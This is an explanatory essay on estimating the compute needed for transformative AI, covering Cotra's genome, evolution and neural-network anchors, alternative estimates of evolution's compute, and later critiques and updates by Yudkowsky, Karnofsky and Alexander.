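Cotra considered two possible meanings of the anchor. One was a prediction that researchers would soon design a model with only 7.5e8 parameters that ran at 1e16 FLOP per second. She was very sceptical, because each parameter would have to take part in about 13 million operations a second, while she expected ordinary networks running at human speed to need at most 1,000 per parameter. She thought that if researchers knew how to get good results from so few parameters, they would already be doing it to save money.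 They would have to understand how the genome produces a brain, or invent something equally good. It was also unclear whether the usual training methods could search through such designs.

She found it more plausible to use the genome as a limit on how much a model has to learn from slow feedback. The model could be an ordinary large network that learned most things from quick feedback, such as predicting the next word. It would need only about as many years-long lessons as the genome has bytes. On this reading, the genome's small size suggests that relatively little had to be learned through evolution over such long periods.

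Cotra doubted this version too, because of a check she made with mice. A mouse has about as many base pairs as a person, so its genome gives the same number of parameters. She supposed that a model a tenth the size of a mouse's brain, running at 1e11 FLOP per second, would be large enough to learn new video games as quickly as people do. If each test took an hour, training it would need

1e11 × 3,600 × 7.5e8 = 2.7e23 FLOP

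which she priced at $2.25 million. Researchers had tried to build models that could learn such skills within minutes and had not succeeded, so she took this as substantial evidence against the anchor.

That evidence has weakened since 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about the same amount of computing, and it could pick up simple new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. Later models do this much better. But GPT-3 had over 200 times as many parameters as the anchor implies, and it learned mainly by predicting text, which gives quick feedback. Its success suggests that such feedback can teach a model to learn. This gives more reason to doubt the five-year horizon than to trust the genome's size.

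If mice and people have genomes of the same size, the number of bytes can't explain why people are better at mathematics. Cotra's formula separates the two species only by brain speed and horizon length.

### Training code or parameters

Kurzweil compared the genome to a program that people write, and Cotra compared it to parameters set during training. A modern AI model has both, and they differ greatly in size. Karpathy's nanoGPT, a minimal program that can train a copy of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, has about 600 lines of code.

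| Item | Approximate size in bytes |
|---|---|
| nanoGPT's code | 2e4 |
| Constrained part of the human genome | 6e7 |
| Parameters of the smallest GPT-2, at two bytes each | 2.5e8 |
| Whole human genome | 7.5e8 |
| Parameters of DeepSeek V4-Pro, at one byte each | 1.6e12 |

Size doesn't settle whether the genome is more like a model's code or its parameters. The genome is much larger than nanoGPT's code and much smaller than the parameters of a leading model, but it is roughly the same size as the parameter file of the smallest GPT-2. The length of the code is also misleading, because nanoGPT relies on PyTorch, a software library with more than a million lines. The genome is also short partly because it relies on machinery already present in the cell.

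It is more useful to compare what a genome and training code each provide before any learning. Training code starts a model with random parameters, and the model is useless until it has seen data. Karpathy's example of the newborn zebra suggests that a genome can supply something closer to a set of working parameters in compressed form. Shuvaev and colleagues built their experiments on this idea. Zador suggested that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name as "supervised learning" for training artificial networks, because the training has to do the work of both evolution and a lifetime's experience. By that account, a trained model's parameters correspond to an adult brain, and no single file corresponds to the genome.

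Other researchers treat the genome more like training code. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) applies the bottleneck to the rules for how connections change with experience, rather than to the connections themselves. Marblestone's suggestion that evolution mainly set the brain's goals and rewards fits this view, because the goal of training is also part of the code. One of Zador's own examples of a short wiring rule, to find whichever network plays the board game Go best, is an instruction to train a network and contains no parameters.

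*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes the genome as containing both innate expectations and mechanisms for learning. This is probably right, and the balance may differ between abilities. Walking and recognising faces appear so early that much of the wiring must be innate. For recent skills such as programming, the genome more likely contributes a good way of learning, as Sutskever argued.

The difference greatly affects forecasts. If the genome is mostly training code, researchers who found equally good code could train a model with about as much computing as one human lifetime, or 1e24 FLOP at Carlsmith's central estimate. If it is mostly parameters that need years of feedback to set, Cotra's figure of 3e33 FLOP is the better guide. The second figure is nine and a half orders of magnitude higher, an increase that would take 13 to 14 years if training compute grew fivefold a year, and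 63 years if it doubled every two years. The lower figure leaves out the search for the code, which took evolution hundreds of millions of years.

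## Evolution as a training run: neurons, energy, molecules or selection

Forecasters have also tried to estimate how many FLOP evolution used to produce the human genome. Cotra's estimate, which she called the evolution anchor, counts the computation performed by all animal brains from the first animals with neurons to modern humans. Her total of 1e41 FLOP is 200 trillion times the compute used to train Grok 4. It depends on her decision to count neural computation, and other choices give totals from 1e29 to 1e60.

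### Why worms dominate the sum

Almost all animals have neurons, so Cotra dated the first nervous systems to the time when animals split from other complex life, about 600 million years ago. That is 1.9e16 seconds, which she rounded to 1e16. For the typical animal over that time she took a nematode, a tiny worm such as *C. elegans*. Between 1e20 and 1e22 nematodes are alive today. *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, and she allowed 1e4 FLOP/s for each animal:

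1e21 animals × 1e4 FLOP/s × 1e16 seconds = 1e41 FLOP

Today's seven or eight billion people, at 1e15 FLOP/s each, perform nearly as much computation as all the nematodes. But there were no people for most of evolutionary history, and Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, put the human population before farming at under 10 million. Even if 10 million people had been alive throughout the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, their brains would have performed only 2e36 FLOP, or 1/50,000 of Cotra's total.

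The estimate of 1e4 FLOP/s for a worm's nervous system comes from counting about one operation per second for each synapse. Simulating the worm's neurons with the Hodgkin–Huxley model would take about 3e8 FLOP/s, which would raise the total to 3e45 FLOP. The more detailed neuron model therefore increases the total by more than four orders of magnitude, while the uncertainty in the number of worms changes it by a factor of ten either way.

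Cotra reasoned that human-designed methods should be at least as efficient as natural selection, so this much computation ought to be enough to train a transformative model. Ahuja and Schmidt (2024), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, call this amount a "soft upper bound". The bound is soft because nothing guarantees it, and Cotra gave about a 10 percent chance that the methods of 2020 would need even more computation.

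She also saw reasons to expect that much less computation would be enough. Animal populations grow as large as their surroundings can feed, which may be far larger than a search for intelligence needs, and luck often decides which animals survive. She still left her central estimate at 1e41, calling this an "easy fudge" to make up for what she had left out, such as the possibility that simulating the DNA of very simple ancestors might take more computation than simulating their few neurons.

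### An earlier count of neurons

Shulman and Bostrom had made a similar estimate eight years before, using insects. They multiplied 1e19 insects by 1e5 neurons each, the number in a fruit fly, and added a factor of ten for all other animals. This gave 1e25 neurons alive at any time, about 30 times as many as Cotra's worms have. They then asked how fast a computer would have to be to simulate a billion years of this activity in one year:

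1e25 neurons × FLOP/s per neuron × 1e9 = required FLOP/s

Their estimate was 1e31 to 1e44 FLOP/s for a run lasting one year (3e7 seconds), or 3e38 to 3e51 FLOP in total. The lower end doesn't follow from their inputs. The coarsest models they mention need 1 to 10 FLOP/s per neuron, which makes the minimum rate 1e34 FLOP/s and the minimum total 3e41 FLOP. Cotra's figure is slightly below the corrected range.

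The number of neurons and the length of time are the same at both ends of this range. The ten orders of magnitude between them come entirely from the choice of neuron model, which varies from one that averages over groups of cells to one that divides each cell into many compartments.

### Counting only the ancestors

Living nematodes are not our ancestors, and their neurons did nothing to improve the human brain. A stricter count would include only animals that could have passed genes on to us. Suppose that this line of descent had a breeding population of a billion worm-like animals at any time:

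1e9 animals × 1e4 FLOP/s × 1e16 seconds = 1e29 FLOP

That is twelve orders of magnitude below Cotra's total and only 200 times Grok 4's. The population of a billion is illustrative, and the sum also assumes every ancestor had a worm's brain. When the vast worm populations are left out, large brains account for more of the total. A breeding population of 10,000, a common estimate for early humans, with brains of 1e15 FLOP/s over the past million years would add about 3e32 FLOP.

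Even the higher of these totals may be too low, because other species, including predators, prey and parasites, affected which of our ancestors survived. A faithful repeat of the process would have to simulate some of these other animals too, but probably not every worm in the soil.

### Energy from the sun

Ege Erdil, who has worked on AI forecasting at Epoch AI, started from energy instead of animals. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, he treated the Earth as a computer with an energy budget of 4e24 joules a year. The Earth takes in this energy from the sun and radiates it into space, where the temperature is about 3 kelvin. Landauer's principle gives the minimum energy needed to erase a bit at a given temperature. At 3 kelvin, the budget allows at most about 1e47 erasures a year.

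Erdil then reduced this figure for four reasons:

- The Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, not 3, which removes two orders of magnitude.
- One FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures, which removes two or three.
- Real physical systems use far more than the minimum energy, which removes four or five.
- Most of the energy has nothing to do with evolution, which removes two or three.

*Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, an online post, estimates 1e36 FLOP a year, or 1e45 over a billion years, and describes this total as big enough to be safe. The energy budget is well measured, but the post lowers the estimate by eleven orders of magnitude, mostly using rough judgements. Ahuja and Schmidt's version of the calculation has a best guess of 6e41 and a range from 6e35 to 6e46.

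The spreadsheet *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution* divides the available energy by the energy needed for one FLOP. It also tries replacing Landauer's minimum with the energy a person uses. Using the brain's energy consumption gives an upper estimate of 6e40 FLOP. Using the whole body's, which is larger for the same amount of thinking, gives 2e40.

Both results are close to Cotra's, but this is weak support for her figure. A brain that performs 1e15 FLOP/s on 20 watts gets 5e13 FLOP from each joule, so Erdil's full energy budget would give

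4e24 joules per year × 1e9 years × 5e13 FLOP per joule = 2e47 FLOP

To get 6e40 at that efficiency, we can count only about one joule in three million. That could be a realistic share for the energy that reaches animals' nervous systems, since plants capture less than 1 percent of sunlight and animals eat only part of what plants produce. But the estimate of that share would then determine the result, and the share is no easier to estimate than the number of worms.

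### Every atom

A blogger who writes as meanderingmoose argued that neurons have no special place in evolution. In *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, he points out that what evolves is DNA. An animal's thoughts affect its genes' success only by helping it to survive and reproduce, and so do its heart, its digestion and the weather. He therefore counted atoms, at one operation per atom per second:

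1e28 atoms per person × 1e10 people × 1e6 for other life and the environment × 1e16 seconds = 1e60 FLOP

The factors in the post multiply to 1e60, not the 1e70 it prints. Ahuja and Schmidt use 1e60 but mistakenly describe it as a simulation of the whole Earth. It covers only about 1e44 of the Earth's roughly 1e50 atoms, so including all of them would raise the total to 1e66.

One operation per atom per second is also far too few. Sandberg and Bostrom's figures for simulating single molecules would raise the total from 1e60 to 1e78, and, as with the pocket calculator, the result would hardly depend on what the atoms do. The blogger is right that selection acts on whole animals, but a program can work out whether an animal finds food without simulating the atoms in its stomach. He didn't expect AI developers to need nearly this much computing.

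| What is counted | Total FLOP | Years to reach it from Grok 4, growing fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| A billion worm-like ancestors at a time | 1e29 | 3 |
| Sunlight, at the body's efficiency (Ahuja and Schmidt) | 2e40 | 19 |
| Sunlight, at the brain's efficiency (Ahuja and Schmidt) | 6e40 | 20 |
| Neurons of 1e21 worms at a time (Cotra) | 1e41 | 20 |
| Neurons, mostly of insects (Shulman and Bostrom, corrected) | 3e41 to 3e51 | 21 to 35 |
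| Sunlight, from Landauer's minimum with deductions (Erdil) | 1e45 | 26 |
| Atoms, at one operation a second (meanderingmoose) | 1e60 | 48 |

Fivefold growth is very unlikely to last for decades, because part of it comes from spending more on each training run. If compute doubled every two years instead, the wait would be about 15 years for the first row, 95 for Cotra's figure and 220 for the last row.

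### What selection adds to the genome

All these totals measure what it would take to simulate evolution. Biologists have also estimated how much information natural selection puts into the genome, and the numbers are far smaller.

Selection adds information by choosing. If animals have twice as many young as can survive, and the better half live, the choice between living and dying supplies at most one bit per animal. In general, if a fraction f survives,

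bits per generation ≤ log2(1 ÷ f)

If one in eight animals survives, selection can add at most three bits of information. This simple limit applies best to animals that reproduce asexually, because each survivor passes on its whole genome. Deaths from bad luck add no information, so the real gain is usually lower.

The geneticist Motoo Kimura made an early estimate, in 1961, of how much information natural selection adds to the genome. A gene variant that starts in a fraction p of the population and spreads to every member adds log2(1/p) bits, so one that starts in one animal out of 1,024 adds ten. For the variant to spread, animals without it have to die or leave fewer young. From the loss he thought a population could bear, Kimura calculated a gain of about 0.29 bits per generation. He put the total since the Cambrian period began, roughly 500 million years ago, at about 1e8 bits, or 12.5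 megabytes.

Robert Worden argued in 1995 that the total information expressed in an animal's body and behaviour can usually grow by no more than a few bits per generation. Only part of the selection acts on the brain, so the limit for the brain is a fraction of a bit. He concluded that the designs of the human and chimpanzee brains differ by at most five kilobytes of genetic information. That is 40,000 bits, or about 0.13 bits per generation over six million years of 20-year generations.

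Sex can raise the limit greatly. The physicist David MacKay analysed a simple model in which many genes each add a little to an animal's fitness. Mixing the parents' genes produces young with widely varying numbers of good variants, so one death can remove many bad variants. In his model, a population without sex gains about one bit per generation, while one with sex and a genome of G bits can gain roughly √G bits. For the 5e8 bits of constrained human DNA, that would be about 22,000 bits per generation. This rate applies while there is plenty to improve, and MacKay assumed that genes don't depend on one another in complicated ways.

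Hledík, Barton and Tkačik derived a more general limit in 2022. They measured information by how far selection moves the gene frequencies in a population from those that mutation and chance alone would produce. This information can grow no faster than the population size multiplied by the cost of selection, which they measured by how much fitness varies or how much selection lowers it. In a large population, this limit allows much more than one bit per generation. They also found that maintaining a bit takes less selection when it is spread over many genes than when selection has to fix one gene exactly.

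These limits differ partly because their authors define information differently, so none of them is the single speed limit of evolution. But the genome's size also caps how much can build up. At one bit a year for 600 million years, selection would add 6e8 bits, or 75 megabytes, which is close to the 62 megabytes of constrained DNA. Even filling the entire genome would take only 6e9 bits. Compared with Cotra's total, one bit a year works out to

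1e41 FLOP ÷ 6e8 bits ≈ 2e32 FLOP per bit

The ratio is so large because 1e21 worms use their neurons all year while one line of descent gains a single bit. Other species gain information too, but a million of them counted separately would still gain only 6e14 bits.

A number of bits isn't a compute requirement until someone decides what each bit costs. In the best case, a developer could gain one bit by comparing two candidate designs and keeping the better one. If each candidate had to live through a human lifetime of 1e24 FLOP, gaining 6e8 bits would take

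6e8 bits × 2 candidates × 1e24 FLOP = 1.2e33 FLOP

This estimate is the same as the genome anchor with one test per byte, because both calculations give each small piece of genetic information its own long test. It is eight orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor. It is also optimistic, because most random changes are useless or harmful, and comparing two bad designs doesn't produce a good one. Large populations help evolution partly by making rare improvements more likely to appear.

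### The cost of an environment

In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022), the forecaster Nuño Sempere objected that Cotra's total leaves out the animals' environment. A neuron's activity depends on what the animal senses, he argued, so a program that reran evolution would have to simulate the environment too. He couldn't say how large the error was, but thought it might be many orders of magnitude.

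Ahuja and Schmidt calculated the total compute for two of his examples, each run for 1e16 seconds. The hardware recommended for the video game Minecraft can perform about 5e11 FLOP/s, which gives 5e27 FLOP. A system used to simulate the Earth's atmosphere can perform about 4e13 FLOP/s, which gives 4e29 FLOP. Either total would add almost nothing to 1e41 FLOP.

These totals assume one shared world simulated in limited detail. If each of the 1e21 worms needed as much computing for its surroundings as Minecraft does, the total would rise to 5e48. A middle option is to give the environment as much computing as the neurons, which would only double the original totals. That allows 1e25 FLOP/s for the Earth's 5e14 square metres, or 2e10 FLOP/s per square metre. One RTX 5090 graphics card would then cover about 5,000 square metres, which might be enough for good physics at the scale of a person but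 not at the scale of a worm in soil.

Shulman and Bostrom noted that evolution had a physically realistic world "for free", but doubted that copying nature closely is the best way to evolve intelligence. Developers could use an artificial world that rewards reasoning, and test a design with far fewer operations than a brain of that design would perform in a lifetime. Cotra also expected an environment to take much less computation than the model learning in it. This is clearly true for language models, since supplying text takes hardly any computation.

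This answers the objection if the question is how much computing AI will need. It works less well if the anchor is meant as a safe upper limit, because nobody knows whether evolution would produce intelligence in a simpler world. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to find the least detailed world that would be enough, and made little progress. They also realised that such an estimate would no longer rest on what evolution used, which was the reason for choosing the anchor.

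In her review of Cotra's report, Jennifer Lin argued that rerunning evolution would also require a set of possible brain designs to search, and bodies to connect the brains to the world. Evolution could vary a brain's wiring in ways that the AI models of 2020 didn't allow, and nobody knows how to describe the full set of possibilities. Lin didn't estimate how much computation this would add, and she didn't think that building the simulated world would delay AI.

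### Blind search

Evolution's inefficiency pushes the estimate the other way. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of the safety lab Apollo Research, thought evolutionary algorithms were so much less efficient than other methods that he would give the anchor a weight of only 3 percent in the forecast.

Shulman and Bostrom list many kinds of waste in evolution. Selection favours whatever helps an animal reproduce, and a bigger brain often doesn't, because it uses energy and takes longer to mature. Where most animals die young, learning has little time to help them. Much selection goes into contests between parasites and immune systems. The same lethal mutations keep occurring, and a species can get stuck with a design that no small change improves, whereas an engineer would try a different one. Shulman and Bostrom thought avoiding this waste could save 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude, and saw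 no good way to narrow this range.

Gradient descent also gets more guidance from each test than evolution does. An animal's survival or death gives about one bit of information about its whole genome, while gradient descent calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the error. For a model with a trillion parameters, one batch of examples yields a trillion of these estimates. Many are noisy or redundant, so the advantage is less than a trillionfold, but it is probably still very large.

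Existing AI systems support this. By Cotra's count, AlphaStar's training took less computation than one second of evolution at the time of the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably like tiny jellyfish. Grok 4's training took about 50 seconds' worth. If AI training were no more efficient than natural selection, neither system could do anything interesting. The comparison somewhat overstates the efficiency of AI training, because Grok 4 learned from text written by people, whose brains had already evolved, and AlphaStar began by imitating human players. Even so, the gap between 50 seconds and 600 million years is so wide that 1e41 FLOP looks like far more than developers will need.

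### A planet where it worked

The most puzzling objection is that we could only have observed a success. Intelligence might evolve on most planets with life, or on only one in 10^1000, to use Shulman and Bostrom's example. Either way, everyone who asks how likely it was lives on a planet where it did evolve. If success was extremely unlikely, rerunning evolution once with 1e41 FLOP would almost certainly fail.

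How much we can infer from our existence about how easily intelligence evolves depends on an unsettled question about probability. Under the self-sampling assumption, observers should reason as if they were picked at random from all observers. This gives no reason to think intelligence evolves easily, because every evolved civilisation finds that it evolved. The self-indication assumption adds that one's own existence favours theories with more observers. There would be many more observers if intelligence evolved easily, so this assumption overwhelmingly favours that view. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that people may object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little evidence, and they also look at what happened on Earth.

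The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a small worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses developed memory and tool use separately from our ancestors. Crows and elephants are also clever, and their lines split from ours long before apes existed. Our existence didn't require any of these animals to become intelligent, so they suggest that getting from simple nervous systems to fairly clever animals is not extraordinarily hard. But no other surviving species has reached human-level intelligence, so the last stage could still be difficult.

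The timing of evolution gives some evidence about that last stage. Robin Hanson, an economist, compared evolution to picking a series of locks in one hour, when one lock would normally take ten hours and another a million years. Among the rare people who open them all in time, each hard lock takes about the same share of the hour, however difficult it is. The time left at the end is also about as long as one hard lock took. The Earth may stay habitable for roughly another billion years, so any hard steps in our history should be hundreds of millions of years apart. The change from apes to humans took only a few million years, so it probably included at most one hard step.

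Erdil used the same model to estimate how much the evolution anchor should rise. If intelligence needs N hard steps, the chance of completing them in time T grows as T^N while the chance is small. In a comment on *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, he takes the chance of success on one planet to be about 1e-20. Making success likely then requires running evolution longer by a factor of

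10^(20 ÷ N)

The factor is only 100 with ten hard steps and about 5 million with three. Ahuja and Schmidt summarise the adjustment as up to six orders of magnitude, which would raise the anchor to 1e47. This is much less than multiplying by the 1e20 planets in Erdil's example. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had pointed out that picking the best of many separate runs is much less useful than doing one run many times longer.

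A single hard step would still require the full twenty orders of magnitude, so the result depends heavily on a model of how life develops that nobody can test on other planets. Erdil argued, though he remained unsure, that no adjustment might be needed if the important abilities all appeared within the past ten million years. The luck could also have come much earlier. Nervous systems may have evolved only once in our line before it split from the octopus's, and Shulman and Bostrom allow that evolving the first neurons could have been difficult in a way biologists haven't noticed. AI developers already have artificial neurons that can learn, so they may not have to repeat that step.

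## Combining the units into one forecast: the 2020 biological anchors report

The lifetime, genome and evolution anchors range from 1e27 to 1e41 FLOP, and Cotra could not prove any of them right. She added three more anchors based on ordinary neural networks the size of a brain, then gave each of the six a probability and combined them into one forecast. Its median date for transformative AI was about 2050. Many forecasters now think that is much too late, mainly because computing and algorithms improved faster than she expected.

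### A network the size of a brain

Cotra began with Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, 1e15 FLOP/s. She raised it tenfold to 1e16, because she expected the network designs of 2020 to be somewhat less efficient than brains. She then had to work out how many parameters such a network would have. In most networks, each parameter takes part in 1 to 100 operations every time the network produces an output. To decide how many outputs a second it would need, she considered how often a synapse receives a spike (0.1 to 2 times a second), how fast people speak and read (2.5 and 4 words a second) and how quickly they react (in 0.1 to 0.25 seconds). These suggested 0.1 to 10 outputs a second, or 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She settled on about 30:

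1e16 ÷ 30 ≈ 3e14 parameters

This is within the usual range for the number of synapses in a brain, 1e14 to 1e15. The agreement isn't independent evidence, since the 1e15 FLOP/s figure comes largely from counting synapses.

The training formula is

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the model's FLOP per subjective second, H is the horizon length in seconds and P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of data points, each of which lasts for one horizon. From the way existing models scaled, Cotra took α to be about 0.8 and K about 1,700. A model with 3e14 parameters would then need

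1,700 × (3e14)^0.8 ≈ 6.5e14 data points

or about two per parameter. At 1e16 FLOP per second, each second of horizon length adds 6.5e30 FLOP to the total. Cotra split the possible horizons into three groups and treated each as a separate anchor.

| Anchor | Range of horizons | Middle of the range | Formula with central values, FLOP | Cotra's median, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 2e32 | 1e31 |
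| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 9 hours | 2e35 | 3e34 |
| Long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 2e38 | 1e38 |

Her medians are lower than the values in the fourth column because she combined a range for every input instead of multiplying single values. The three rows use the same model and differ only in the horizon, which moves her median by seven orders of magnitude. Six of those follow directly from the formula.

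### How long each lesson has to be

Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty for these anchors. Her argument for a long horizon assumes that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Ordinary training methods are far less efficient, so developers might have to train a model to become a good learner. Evolution produced good learners by selecting among animals that lived for months or years. Telling which of two similar models learns better might also take months or years of experience.

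She also saw several ways to avoid such long tests. People can judge a single step without waiting for its results, as parents do when they praise children for brushing their teeth. A model can learn short steps of reasoning and combine them into longer chains. Skills can carry over from short tasks to longer ones. OpenAI's Dota 2 program beat human players in games of about 20 minutes, although its training had a horizon of about two minutes.

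Most real training would mix lessons of different lengths, so Cotra built a simple model of the mixture. A fraction q of the data goes to the shortest lessons, the same fraction of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on. The average horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years, about 150,000 times longer, if q is 0.2. Nobody knew the right value of q, and the choice can change the training total by about five orders of magnitude.

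### Six weights and a date

| Anchor | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, with Cotra's thousandfold adjustment | 1e27 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3e33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3e34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 10% |
| None of these is enough | – | 10% |

Before combining the anchors, Cotra removed almost all the probability below 1e23 FLOP (AlphaStar's training total) and part of the probability between 1e23 and 1e27 FLOP, because companies could probably have afforded training runs of those sizes already. This removed about 30 percent of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median to 1e28 FLOP. For the last row, she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

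Cotra chose the weights by judgement and said that other people might reasonably choose different ones. She thought the medium horizon was most likely because methods for shortening the horizon would probably work in part.

The report used three more assumptions to turn the requirement into a date, which the blogger Scott Alexander summarised in Astral Codex Ten (2022). The first was that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years. The second was that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. The third was that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1 percent of national income. The resulting forecast was a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

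### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy so differently. He argued that they also use computation very differently, so matching the brain's FLOP is no better a guide to when human-level AI will arrive than matching its watts.

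Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, answered in a passage Alexander quotes that he would take a forecast based on power seriously if power met the conditions he thought computation met. There would have to be a way to leave out wasted power and no better measure available. AI would also have to improve steadily as its useful power increased, and show insect-like abilities at around insect-level power.

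This is a good defence of FLOP as a unit for comparing AI models, since models improve fairly predictably with more training compute. It is a weaker defence of the anchors, because FLOP can track progress well even if human-level ability doesn't arrive at the amount of compute a brain uses.

Yudkowsky's second argument was that the compute AI requires depends on what researchers know, and nobody can plot their knowledge on a graph. Cotra's model included better algorithms, but he thought it treated them far too simply. By his calculation, her rate of algorithmic progress implied that the methods of 2006, given only about 50 times more compute, could have matched any AI system of 2021. He considered this absurd because the networks of 2006 stopped improving when researchers added more than a few layers.

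In the online discussion that followed, Mark Xu replied that every method has a range in which extra compute helps. New methods mostly extend that range and save only a moderate amount of compute within the old one. Christiano's chess results fit this description. With modern software, a team could have won the 1995 computer chess championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's compute, while modern hardware would have cut the cost by much more than a factor of 1,000. Software mattered far more for reaching the 2015 standard, because the old programs could hardly reach it at any speed. The measured gain from better algorithms therefore depends on the chosen level of performance, which later turned out to be a serious problem for Cotra's forecast.

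Yudkowsky also expected the forecast to be too late. He suggested that if people insisted on using biology, they could treat evolution's computation and a single brain's as two ends of a scale, with research moving the compute needed to build AI away from evolution's and towards the brain's. But he acknowledged that Moravec's forecast had been too early, and that a new method could need more compute, as deep learning had. Carl Shulman replied that new methods tend to appear once researchers have enough compute to try them, so hardware is still a reasonable guide.

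His last complaint was about "Platt's law", a joke that forecasters always expect strong AI in 30 years. Cotra's median was 32 years away. Matthew Barnett tested the law on a collection of past forecasts and found a poor fit until he left out all dates after 2100. After that, the median forecast was 25 years ahead. A good fit would be a reason to suspect that forecasters adjust uncertain inputs until the answer sounds sensible, but it wouldn't show that Cotra's calculation was wrong.

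### Alexander's verdict in 2022

Alexander added his own parody, in which a Victorian scientist notices that the moon travels through space and predicts that people will build spaceships once ships are as big as the moon. The scientist extrapolates the growth of ocean liners, fudges the figures a little, and gets 2052.

He still gave the biological comparison some credit. He came to think the brain's computation was worth knowing because of Shulman's argument and Christiano's finding that nature usually beats human technology by only a few orders of magnitude. He concluded, "I do not make an update of literally zero upon reading it". Cotra's date was close to what he already believed, to the 2052 median on the forecasting site Metaculus, and to the 2062 median in a survey of 352 AI experts.

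Karnofsky made weaker claims for the method than its critics assumed. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, he called it the forecast he found most informative, but considered its many uncertain assumptions a weakness. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he argued that it was useful for setting limits on when transformative AI would arrive, even if most of the criticisms were right.

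### Faster growth than expected

By February 2026, when Alexander returned to the subject in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, most of the forecasts he discussed ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. He thought Cotra had been right that more compute would keep producing better AI. Her main mistake was about effective compute, which measures better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. Open Philanthropy gives the formula as

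effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Alexander used a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who compared earlier assumptions with Epoch AI's data. Effective compute had grown by a factor of 10.7 a year. Physical compute contributed a factor of 3.6, and better algorithms contributed another factor of 3.0. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* also reports that models become three times cheaper to develop each year. Cotra had expected algorithms to improve by only about 30 percent a year.

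She had based that on a 2020 study of image classifiers. By 2019, researchers could match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 program, with 44 times less compute, so the compute needed had halved about every 16 months. Cotra chose a slower rate because she expected progress on transformative AI to be harder. But according to Alexander, later research found that efficiency improves much faster on difficult tasks than on easy ones like AlexNet's, where researchers have already found most of the savings. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

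Over ten years, threefold gains each year multiply efficiency by 59,000, while gains of 30 percent a year multiply it by 14. The difference is 3.6 orders of magnitude, about the same as the gap between one horizon group and the next.

Alexander says that Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year in total. This is probably too high for most of the period she covered. Her trends after 2025 were a factor of about 1.3 a year from hardware, 1.3 from algorithms and 1.4 from spending, which multiply to about 2.5. GPT-3, from 2020, took 3e23 FLOP to train. Starting from there, we can calculate when the largest training run would reach each anchor at a steady rate of growth:

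| Anchor | 2.5-fold a year | 3.6-fold a year | 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime (1e27) | 2029 | 2026 | 2023 |
| Short horizon (1e31) | 2039 | 2034 | 2027 |
| Genome (3e33) | 2045 | 2038 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon (3e34) | 2048 | 2040 | 2031 |
| Long horizon (1e38) | 2056 | 2046 | 2034 |
| Evolution (1e41) | 2064 | 2051 | 2037 |

With 3.6-fold growth, the medium-horizon anchor gives a date 12 years before Cotra's median. With 2.5-fold growth, it gives 2048, which is much closer to her median.

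Cotra's requirements assume the algorithms of 2020, so it is misleading to compare them directly with the FLOP of later training runs. If efficiency has tripled every year, Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP in 2025 was worth

5e26 × 3^5 ≈ 1.2e29 FLOP

with 2020 algorithms. That is over 100 times the lifetime anchor, even after Cotra's thousandfold adjustment, and Grok 4 did not transform the economy. It is also about 80 times less than the short-horizon anchor, so the other five anchors remain untested.

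### How much the choice of anchor matters

The lifetime and evolution anchors are 14 orders of magnitude apart. At 3.6-fold yearly growth, the difference is worth

14 ÷ log10(3.6) ≈ 25 years

and at 10.7-fold growth it is worth about 14 years. At 2.5-fold growth it would be 35 years. Faster growth makes every disagreement about units less important, but it doesn't make the extremes agree. A forecaster who accepts the lifetime anchor should have expected transformative AI in about 2023, and one who accepts the evolution anchor should still expect it in about 2037.

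Alexander argues that the choice hardly affected Cotra's forecast, because keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result. This medium-horizon anchor has 35 percent of the weight below it and 35 percent above it, counting the 10 percent for "none of these" as above. The middle of the combined distribution therefore has to fall close to this anchor, wherever the lowest and highest anchors lie.

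His claim is right about the median, but only because he kept the middle anchor. At 2.5-fold growth, keeping only the short horizon would move the date nine years earlier, and keeping only the long horizon would move it eight years later. At 10.7-fold growth, the date would move four years earlier or three years later. Dropping the other anchors also removes most of the forecast's uncertainty about early and late dates, which anyone planning for either would want to know.

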